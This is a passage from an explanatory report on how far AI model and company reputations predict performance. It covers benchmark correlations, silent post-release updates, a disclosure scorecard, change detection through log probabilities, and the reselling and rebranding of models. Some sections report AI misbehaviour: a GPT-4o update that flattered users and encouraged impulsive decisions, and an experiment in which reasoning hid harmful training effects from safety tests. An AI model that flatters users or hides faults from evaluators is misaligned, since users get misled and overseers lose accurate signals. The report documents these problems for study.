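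Some pairs of benchmarks rank models much more similarly than others. Models that did well at analysing scientific data also tended to do well at airline customer service (0.59). Models that did well at everyday web research, such as finding a gym near a park with early classes, tended to do worse at fixing software faults (−0.40). Rankings are noisy when benchmarks have few tasks and few models in common, so the true agreement is probably higher than 61%. Princeton researchers ran the leaderboard that produced these scores, so companies' favourable self-reporting can't explain the differences in ranking.

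Models from the same company also scored quite differently in Potatmitis and colleagues' tests. Averaged over the six kinds of problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first of 12 with 0.76, DeepSeek V3.2 came second with 0.65, and DeepSeek R1 came last with 0.23. The two DeepSeek models were further apart than OpenAI's best and worst, which scored 0.62 and 0.45. The developer accounts for 55% of the variation among the 12 averages, compared with 45% if developer labels were assigned at random. Someone who judged DeepSeek by R1 would have overlooked the second-best model.

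R1's score may understate its ability. It got zero on sonnets in every run, which looks more like trouble with the required format or the length limit than an inability to rhyme. But a customer who needed sonnets in that format would have got no usable ones.

There is also good evidence that models have a more general ability. Hardy and colleagues used all nine benchmarks to estimate each model's general ability, removing the effects of particular tasks and scaffolds, and compared the estimates with four outside benchmarks. When an outside benchmark overlapped with one of the nine, they excluded that one from the nine used for the estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the estimates ranked about 90% of pairs of models correctly, compared with about 76% for plain average scores. Across all four outside benchmarks, the figures were 89% and 73%. Each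 comparison covered only six to 20 models, too few to be sure that the estimates beat the plain averages, but both did much better than chance.

These results are compatible with the small share for general ability. A benchmark contains dozens or hundreds of different tasks, and a model's unexpected failures on some may be offset by unexpected successes on others, so the total score depends largely on general ability. These differences don't average out in the bookkeeper's work because a hundred receipts are nearly the same task repeated, so an assistant that is unusually bad with receipts will be bad with most of them.

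### How people generalise

Uneven ability does the most harm when people expect a model to be good at tasks it does badly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tried to measure these expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They describe people watching a model answer some questions, guessing where else it will succeed, and then using it there. How well the model serves them depends on both which questions it can answer and how accurately they guess which ones those are.

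A model can be at least as good as another on every question and still serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users who see the first model's limits give it only arithmetic, while those who see the second handle arithmetic and multivariable calculus may well assume that it can do single-variable calculus and give it those problems too.

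Suppose, for example, that the user has 100 questions of each kind and can answer any of them himself in a minute. The arithmetic model leaves him 200 minutes of work. The better model answers every question but gets 100 wrong. Fixing those mistakes takes him 50 minutes if each takes half a minute, and 1,000 minutes if each takes ten. The better model is therefore the worse choice if a mistake takes more than two minutes to fix.

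To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, literature and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so they evidently don't take every right answer as a sign that a model is good at everything. Vafa and colleagues had to train a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds. It became good at predicting which pairs would, so people generalise in consistent ways. The researchers suggest this resembles how we judge other people's expertise. If someone can do college physics, we presume they can do elementary maths, but we learn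 nothing about their knowledge of Japanese literature.

But models don't always have the pattern of abilities that such a person would have. Vafa and colleagues compared several models with people's expectations and found that larger models matched those expectations better when the stakes were low. When the stakes were high, the largest models did worse, because a few good answers made people overconfident. GPT-4 could do worse than weaker models on the questions that people would have chosen to give it. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have different or fewer gaps. But if the best-known companies tend to sell the most capable models, their customers may be especially likely to trust a model with a task just beyond its abilities.

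The survey named no model or company. A reputation would mostly affect people's estimates before they see any answers, and the researchers concentrated on how those estimates changed afterwards. Their result therefore can't show whether people who are cautious about generalising from one answer are equally cautious about generalising from a famous name. They may be less cautious, since a name isn't tied to a particular question that would remind them what it is evidence about.

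*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, some of them with OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced clearly better results. On a business problem designed to be beyond the model, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The company, the model and the kind of user were the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted from OpenAI's reputation that GPT-4 would improve results on one kind of task and worsen them on the other.

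### How specific a reputation should be

If a general reputation is a poor guide to performance on a single task, a narrower one such as "good at debugging Python" should help more than "good at AI". It does so only if a company's strength at that task persists from one model to the next, so part of the formula's model-task interaction would have to come from the developer. For example, a company might train every model on the same good collection of programming exercises. Tendencies to abstain persisted across two generations of Google's Flash models and Anthropic's models, at least on similar tests.

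Suppose that, in the invented variances, 15 of the 40 units of interaction come from the developer and 25 from the individual model. Knowing exactly how good each company usually is at debugging would then explain 35% of the variance in debugging ability between models, compared with 20% for knowing only how good each company is in general.

But people can only estimate a company's usual debugging ability from a few earlier models, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. The table shows a programmer's typical error in predicting a new model's debugging score by different methods, assuming that scores for the task have a standard deviation of ten points and that the company hasn't changed.

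| What the programmer goes by | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The average debugging score of all companies' models | 10.0 points |
| The company's general level, known exactly | 8.9 points |
| The debugging score of one earlier model from the company | 11.4 points |
| The average debugging score of two earlier models | 9.9 points |
| The average debugging score of five earlier models | 8.8 points |
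| The company's usual debugging level, known exactly | 8.1 points |

Judging a new model by one earlier model is worse than ignoring the company, because the programmer expects the new model to repeat the old one's luck and peculiarities. With these numbers, he would need debugging scores for at least five earlier models before the company's reputation for debugging became a better guide than its general reputation. He could do better by giving a short record less weight, but no weighting makes up for a missing record. A company's general reputation for AI rests on evidence from many tasks, while its reputation for debugging Python may rest on what a colleague said about last year's model.

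"Good at programming" can also cover distinct skills. Of two programming benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, one tests repairs to real software and the other tests solutions to contest puzzles. Agreement between the two rankings of models was 0.03, which is practically none. The figure is rough because few models took both tests, and they often used different scaffolds, but it gives no support to the idea that a company known for winning programming contests will also be good at repairs.

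Reputations carry over better between tasks that draw on the same knowledge. Among the 12 models that Potatmitis and colleagues tested, scores on university science problems correlated at 0.94 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Scores on arithmetic puzzles correlated at only 0.12 with scores on questions about facts scattered over several documents. A reputation for being "good at hard science questions" is therefore probably a fair guide for someone with a new science question, even though science is a wide field. A reputation for being "good at reasoning" would cover both the arithmetic puzzles and the questions about scattered facts, but it would predict little about a model's performance on either.

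An agent's reputation is useful only if it covers the scaffold, the software in which the model runs, as well as the model. An accounting firm may truthfully report that a company's model is excellent at reconciling accounts, but the firm used it inside software built to read bank statements. A bookkeeper who runs the same model in a general-purpose agent loses whatever part of that success came from the software. Results from GAIA suggest this loss could change which company's model does the job best.

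## Changes made to a model after release

A bookkeeper might try an assistant on his receipts in March, like it and recommend it to a colleague, who signs up in September. The colleague sees the same name, logo and price, but the company may have changed the assistant several times in between. Some of those changes could make it sort receipts better or worse, and the colleague will often have no way of finding out.

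Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call an update silent if it materially affects what users get and the company does not publicly disclose it. The definition includes an undisclosed change to a safety filter, even if the company leaves the model itself alone, but excludes documented upgrades, however large.

### What can change under one name

An answer on the screen depends on several things besides the model. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

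| Part | What it is | What a change could do to the receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters the model learned in training | Further training in friendliness could make it worse at tax categories |
| Numerical precision | How many digits the computer keeps for each weight | Rounding to save money could cause a few more mistakes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation | An instruction to be brief could make it leave out its doubts |
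| Safety filter | A separate program that screens requests and answers | A stricter filter could reject a gun shop's receipts |
| Routing | Software that decides which model answers a request | Short requests could go to a smaller model |
| Alias | A name that the provider can point at new versions | The same name could lead to a different model |

Changes outside the weights can matter a lot. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. The company's side blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

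Programmers usually reach a model through an API, where they can often choose between a snapshot, which is one fixed version, and an alias, which can switch to newer versions. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so praise from one spring could concern a model several versions old by the following winter. DeepSeek publishes release notes, so a careful programmer can keep up. People who use a chatbot in a browser seldom get a choice of snapshots, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

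*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Performance improved on some tasks and fell on others (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, *You've Changed*, 2025), and formatting and safety behaviour also shifted (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026). The comparison showed that behaviour under one brand name can differ considerably after three months. The versions were openly different, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so the comparison did not show that OpenAI had secretly altered a fixed version.

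*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a more recent study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, so anyone still relying on the first result for a safety decision would have been wrong.

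Kaplan's experiments suggest that a change in settings can expose a fault that earlier tests missed. He trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Companies shorten reasoning to save time and money, so a model that passed safety tests with long reasoning may not be as safe with less. Kaplan deliberately trained the model on harmful advice and saw reasoning hide the effects in only one small model, so it is unclear how often this happens in commercial products.

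### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much outsiders can learn about changes made to a model after release. It has 29 questions about companies that sell access to their own models, such as whether customers can choose an exact version that will not silently change, whether release notes describe changes in behaviour, and whether the terms of service allow benchmarking. The maximum score is 37 points. One person scored nine companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores.

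The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. The table also shows each company's grade in the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index, if the index rated it.

| Company | Scorecard points | Share of the points available to it | Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | C |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | not rated |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | C+ |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% | C |
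| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | F |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | F |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | F |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | not rated |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | D+ |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the seven companies that appear in both ratings, as expected, since both reward publishing. Meta drops from fourth to last, but its API was open only as a preview or through a waiting list for part of the study, so its low score partly reflects what the rater could inspect.

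All nine companies put a version or date in their models' API names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one version. Two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to. Eight keep public release notes, which mostly announce new models and prices. Only three or four describe changes in how existing versions behave (the paper gives both numbers), and two flag changes that matter for safety. Seven companies also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot it uses.

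The gap that matters most for reputation is between a company's published safety tests and the model a customer gets. Seven companies publish safety figures, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one it tested. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while its API offers a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI doesn't say in the report which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest because it names the fixed version it tested, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

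Better proof that a model has not changed is technically possible. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents. A tester who records the code can check later that the deployment is identical.

Customers could instead test the models themselves, but six of the nine companies have terms that may discourage it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, restrict the use of their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that this language could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was reportedly among its concerns. These terms are unlikely to affect a bookkeeper who tests an assistant on his own receipts, but they might affect an organisation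 that publishes comparisons.

The scorecard measures disclosure, so it can't show how often a company changes its models. A company that changes its model every week and documents each change would outscore one that never changes its model and publishes nothing. A second rater might also have read some borderline documents differently, and gaps of a point or two, such as the one between OpenAI and Cohere, are too small to mean much.

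### When a company should have to tell

Rules on AI often require companies to report a "material" or "substantial" change without specifying what counts as one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers in place of such words:

- A capability trigger applies when an update moves scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses, or adds a dangerous ability that it lacked. The company would then have to repeat its full safety evaluation.
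- A drift trigger applies when the answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold under an unchanged name. The company would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the company changes a system prompt, filter, routing rule, search system, tool or time allowance. The company would have to log the change publicly by a deadline.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, so somebody would still have to decide how much drift is too much. A company could also tune its model to keep its answers to the fixed prompts steady while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting approved testers keep some secret, but admit that this would only reduce the problem. The component trigger is the easiest to apply because a company knows, without measuring anything, when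 it has edited a component such as the system prompt.

### Detecting a change from outside

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect changes to a model without the company's help. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before choosing each one it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these logarithms.

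These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the computers process different users' requests together, so a single difference doesn't show that the model has changed. The researchers collect one batch of replies, then another batch later, and average the logarithm for each token in each batch. Suppose one token averages −0.5 in the first batch and −0.8 in the second, and another averages −1.6 and −1.5. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.2. The researchers then shuffle all the replies into two random batches many times and recalculate the mean difference each time. If only two of 1,000 shuffles give a mean difference of 0.2 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation and the model has probably changed.

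In laboratory trials on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the one-letter method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. It would score a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test using 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the one-letter method and $332 with the algebra questions.

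Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 API endpoints, each a single model offered by one of ten providers, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models, but most of the endpoints ran such models. If OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure sold only closed models and the other seven providers only open ones, which fits the counts, the open models had about 1.1 suspected changes a year and the closed ones about 0.3. Whoever runs an open-weight model can evidently change the precision or the software, though users might expect the most stability from these models because the published weights never change. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details when the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

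The researchers suspected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate there would have been about six, and the probability of seeing none would be about 0.3%. This is good evidence that OpenAI's API was steadier than most, although the data are still consistent with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The researchers did not monitor ChatGPT, so this result does not cover it.

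The live monitoring used a much stricter threshold than the laboratory trials, so it may have missed many smaller changes. It counted a change only when the average logarithm moved by more than 1, meaning that probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7, and when the shift was far larger than the endpoint's usual variation. It also doesn't show whether a change matters. One of the 37 changes it counted was probably a superficial one in how the software turned numbers into text, and nobody confirmed any of the 37. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return the numbers this method requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a newer test that works without them and reports a trial on 131 endpoints.

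### Two companies' accounts of their own failures

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

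OpenAI tested the update before release, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began returning to the previous version on Monday. It had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

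This is a problem for anyone who judges a model by its popularity, because users' approval helped to cause the fault and then helped it pass testing. Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger might well have missed the fault too, because OpenAI's own benchmarks did. Their component trigger covers changes to prompts, filters and routing, but not further training. A drift trigger would have had the best chance of detecting the fault, provided that some of the fixed prompts invited flattery.

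Anthropic's case took much longer to resolve. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. From 5 August, the company mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change on 29 August in how it spread the load increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, could drop the most probable next word from consideration.

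Anthropic's tests did not catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Even if every misdirected request in early August had gone wrong, an average score would have fallen by less than one point. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it, so a few people got much worse results than the average suggested. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, shows that the company announced the causes on 12 September and published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

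Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If so, it didn't hide a decision to lower quality, and a duty to disclose changes would have helped only a little, because a company can't report a change it doesn't know it has made. It could have disclosed the load change of 29 August, but hardly anyone would read a list of every routine adjustment.

The bookkeeper knows about both cases because the companies published detailed accounts. As with the security incidents of 2026, a company that has published no such account may still have had such failures.

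### Complaints and rising standards

In both cases users complained before the company explained itself, so a wave of complaints can reasonably be taken as a sign that a model has got worse, although people also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on the site now called Arena, where voters could also reject both answers as bad. The study kept only votes on versions that should not change, either dated snapshots or models with published weights.

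Voters were more likely to reject both models when the same pair appeared again later. The share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Meanwhile, models on the site improved, and the average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site ended about where it started.

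People's choices between the two answers barely changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Claims that a model was good therefore went out of date much faster than claims that it was better than another model. Attack success rates followed a similar pattern, as the rates changed but the ranking of four developers persisted.

The providers could have altered the models that the researchers treated as fixed, and the later monitoring suggests that hosted open-weight models do change. But 17 of the 18 most-judged models showed the same rise. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly trend from other models' votes and subtracted it, a model's average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Separate faults at many companies are unlikely to have produced such a uniform pattern. People may also have asked harder questions in ways that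 the researchers' checks missed, since the data contain no prompts or answers. The votes end in August 2024 and come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots, so the current pace could be different.

Users' complaints that a product has got worse can still be correct. In spring 2026, programmers complained for weeks about Anthropic's Claude Code programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three separate changes to the product. It had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug then made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt reduced the quality of its code, as LeadDev reports. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic said that its API was unaffected, so a benchmark run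 through the API would have missed these problems.

These cases can't show how often complaints are right, because companies publish such accounts only when they find a fault. The timing and spread of complaints are more informative. When users' standards rise, complaints about all models grow gradually, while a fault usually causes complaints about one company's product from a particular date. In August 2025, negative reports about Claude jumped on the same day as the load change. Gradual, widespread complaints can also hide a real fault, and Anthropic says it found the first reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

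### When an old reputation should expire

Schlicker and colleagues suggested putting an expiry date on performance figures. For AI models, it is better to discard evidence in response to an event than on a set date, and which evidence to discard depends on the event.

| Event | Evidence that should expire |
|---|---|
| The provider points an alias at a new version | Test scores and personal experience of the old version on particular tasks |
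| The provider changes a filter, system prompt, routing rule or reasoning setting | Results that depend on that part, such as refusal rates after a filter change |
| The provider retires a snapshot | Everything about that snapshot, except as part of the company's record |
| The company drops a practice, such as outside testing before release | Any trust that rested on the practice |

A company's general reputation can outlast most of these events because it rests on several models. Two generations of Anthropic's models, for example, tended to abstain. But a reputation that rests entirely on models that are no longer available should not count as evidence about a particular current product until newer results support it. How much to discount old evidence that is still relevant is a separate question.

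Users aren't told about silent updates, so they also need a limit on how long they rely on a test result. If suspected changes arrive at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, an endpoint has a 19% chance of having changed after three months, 35% after six and 58% after a year. Someone who will accept at most a 25% chance of a change should test again after four months. These figures are a rough guide, because rates differ between providers (Fireworks had 2.2 changes a year) and many changes would not affect the user's task. If an alias switches to a new model every two months, as deepseek-chat did, a test result from three months ago probably describes a different model.

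Retesting doesn't have to take long. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. It defines drift as the probability that two versions treat the same request differently, for example when one answers and the other abstains. Suppose the bookkeeper keeps 100 receipts whose categories he knows. In March the assistant sorts 90 and leaves ten to him. In September it again sorts 90, but six of those are receipts it used to leave to him, and it now leaves him six that it used to sort. The totals are the same, but the drift is 12%. He should also count the right answers, because this measure would show no drift if the assistant sorted the same receipts into different categories.

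Some disagreement between runs is normal, even when the model hasn't changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked one version the same questions twice, and Kaplan reports that it contradicted itself at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The bookkeeper should therefore run his receipts twice in March to learn how much the assistant's answers vary without an update.

A firm that builds the assistant into its own software can also block each update automatically until it passes the firm's tests, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes. This works only if the firm can keep using the old version in the meantime, and just five of the nine companies on the scorecard document a version name that customers can use to stay on one version. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) questions whether even a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 still runs in the configuration that testers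 evaluated a month earlier. The one-letter test found no change in that snapshot on OpenAI's own API between June and December 2025, but it did find one in GPT-4o on Azure.

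## Products and brands that share an underlying model

A model sold under one name can behave differently on different services, as GPT-4o can on Azure and OpenAI. Products with unrelated names can also run the same model. A bookkeeper who asks a second assistant to check the first needs to know which case applies.

Users often can't tell who developed the model in a product, because several companies may stand between them and the developer. For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people who make, deploy or buy products that contain language models. In their example, a company such as Meta or Mistral trains a general model, another like Fireworks.AI adapts it, and a third like Salesforce builds an application around it. A fourth company offers the application to its customers, who may see only that company's name. They conclude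 that people can rely on a system too much or too little when they don't know the chain behind it, or when more powerful companies in the chain leave them little choice.

Four situations can mislead someone who goes by names.

| Situation | What the bookkeeper sees | What he may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One model under several brands | Two apps with different names give the same answer | Two independent assistants have confirmed it |
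| One brand with several makers' models | One app answers well on Monday | The same model will answer on Tuesday |
| One open model on several hosts | Two services sell the same model name | The services are interchangeable |
| Different models with the same mistakes | Two makers' models agree | The answer is almost certainly right |

### One model under several brands

Apple's new Siri, presented in June 2026 as Siri AI, shows how hard it can be to say whether two brands share a model. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, writes that it runs on a custom Gemini model, and Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, also says that Google's models power it. In October, Apple told journalists that Siri AI is not Gemini, according to Expansión's *No es Gemini* (2026). Apple said that it used the technology beneath Gemini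 to train its own models, which run on its own infrastructure, and that it does not use Google's finished consumer models or apps. Expansión adds that Apple will pay Google $1 billion a year and that Siri AI builds on a custom model with about 1.2 trillion parameters.

These descriptions may all be accurate, but a buyer who goes by reputation would judge Siri by Google's record under the first two and by Apple's under the last. Both records are relevant. Models that Apple trained with Gemini's help probably have some of Gemini's knowledge and some of its gaps. They might not share its habits of refusing or abstaining, because later training can change those, as it changed safety in DeepSeek's retrained versions of Alibaba's models. Someone who asks Siri to check an answer from Gemini may be consulting a closely related model, and Apple's statement does not show how closely related.

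Two models' wrong answers can suggest a link between their brands that no company has announced. Right answers are weaker evidence, since any two good models will often agree on them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions (22%), and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these, or all but about four. By comparison, two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built from a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the answers can't show whether the two models have a common base or are connected in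 some other way.

Asking an assistant which model it is doesn't reliably identify the underlying model either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about their identity. The models usually gave a family name and a developer, but they answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. When Google's, Mistral's and Alibaba's models were given a system prompt stating that they were Meta's LLaMA, they named their true makers much less often. A company that rebrands another company's model can add a similar one-sentence prompt.

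### One brand with several makers' models

Siri also illustrates the opposite arrangement, in which one product uses several models. Expansión reports that Apple's system handles about 60% of requests on the device and sends the rest to larger models in Apple's cloud, including one that specialises in images. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* notes that users never see the names of these models, such as AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, and have no menu for choosing between them. The reviewer at first distrusted Siri because he couldn't tell how it was handling his questions. He later came to enjoy not having to choose a model. That convenience is a good reason to use an assistant, but it doesn't show that the answers are right.

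Siri can also pass questions to another company's model. Astera's *В коде iOS 27 нашли возможность заменить ИИ Siri* reports that Siri's "Ask…" menu currently supports only OpenAI's ChatGPT. Unreleased code would let Anthropic's Claude handle requests too, and might let an outside model replace Apple's own in the cloud. Apple has not opened these functions to users and may never do so. But when a friend says that Siri got a hard question right, the answer may already have come from a small model on the phone, a larger one in Apple's cloud, or OpenAI's model.

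Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Siri's phone model sorts 70% of receipts correctly and its cloud model 90%. If the phone handles 60% of requests, Siri's overall accuracy is 78%, which is eight points too high for the phone model and 12 points too low for the cloud model. If Siri sends long invoices to the cloud and keeps short receipts on the phone, someone who tested it on invoices will expect 90% accuracy on receipts and get 70%. Users can track each model's accuracy separately if the product labels each answer with the model that wrote it. Without the label, they can learn only how accurate the brand is on their usual mix of requests.

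### One open model on several hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight models and sell access to them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied such hosts in the last quarter of 2025. Their data came from AI Ping, a service that forwards customers' requests to many hosts. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

Most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, but service varied much more. Some hosts handled over a million requests with fewer than 0.3% slow responses, while others approached 5% with less traffic. The researchers do not publish the cut-off for "slow". Hosts also had different limits on text length, and a host with too low a limit can't do a long task at all. If the bookkeeper wants an assistant to compare a year of bank statements, one host may accept the whole file and another reject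 it, although both sell the same model.

Hosts of the same DeepSeek model also differed in how they reported failed requests. Some signalled success and sent back an empty reply, so the customer's software could not tell a failure from a blank answer. An accounting program that read the blank as "no receipts found" would lose the receipts without warning. DeepSeek's reputation as the model's developer can't predict a fault that the host introduced.

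Hosts also change over time. For several models, replies began sooner in the last week of the study than in the first week after the model appeared, so an early test may understate a host's later speed. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the hosts gave equally good answers. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, whose service is more useful if hosts differ. They calculate, for example, that choosing a host for each request cut the cost of one model by 37.8% compared with the official price.

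### Unofficial resellers

Closed models also have unofficial sellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. Customers use them to avoid high prices or because the developer does not sell in their country. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then bought access to eight models from three popular resellers and compared the answers with those from the official services.

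On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of three resellers. On legal questions, the resellers scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than the official service. A customer who knew the model only through a reseller might have concluded that Google makes poor models.

The evidence suggests that the resellers did not secretly run a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting program, which sends set questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. It identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers ran the real model with its step-by-step reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. That would fit the results, but nobody has confirmed it.

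The three resellers scored between 36.6% and 37.3%, and each gave answers consistent with the official service's on 49.6% of the questions. Services that differ so little may buy from the same supplier or use the same settings, although Zhang and colleagues say that performance alone can't establish the cause. Someone who tried all three could have been testing the same service each time.

For 11 of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one on sale. One reseller's GPT-4o mini, for example, resembled a small model from Alibaba. Two resellers' GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only two to eight points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute may score nearly as well on standard tests. The fingerprint is at least as likely to have misidentified the model in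 these two cases, since a model that small would normally score much lower. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the fingerprinting program was wrong 4% of the time, but they tried only six arrangements.

Resellers can also make a developer look better than it is. On a set of harmful requests in disguised wording, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resellers' versions scored 0.67 or 0.68. Safety researchers who used a reseller would have judged Google's model safer than it is. Some published findings about well-known models may contain errors of this kind, because 116 of the 187 papers had passed peer review.

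Among the resellers, higher prices were not associated with smaller losses of accuracy, although 24 combinations are too few to rule out a modest link. The results cover three services between September and December 2025, so they provide little evidence about documented hosts such as Azure.

### Checking which model a host runs

A host can save money by answering with a smaller model, or a compressed version of the advertised one, while still charging full price. A substitution audit tests for this. The auditor assumes that the host's answers come from the advertised model, then checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. A good audit rarely flags an honest host or misses a substitution.

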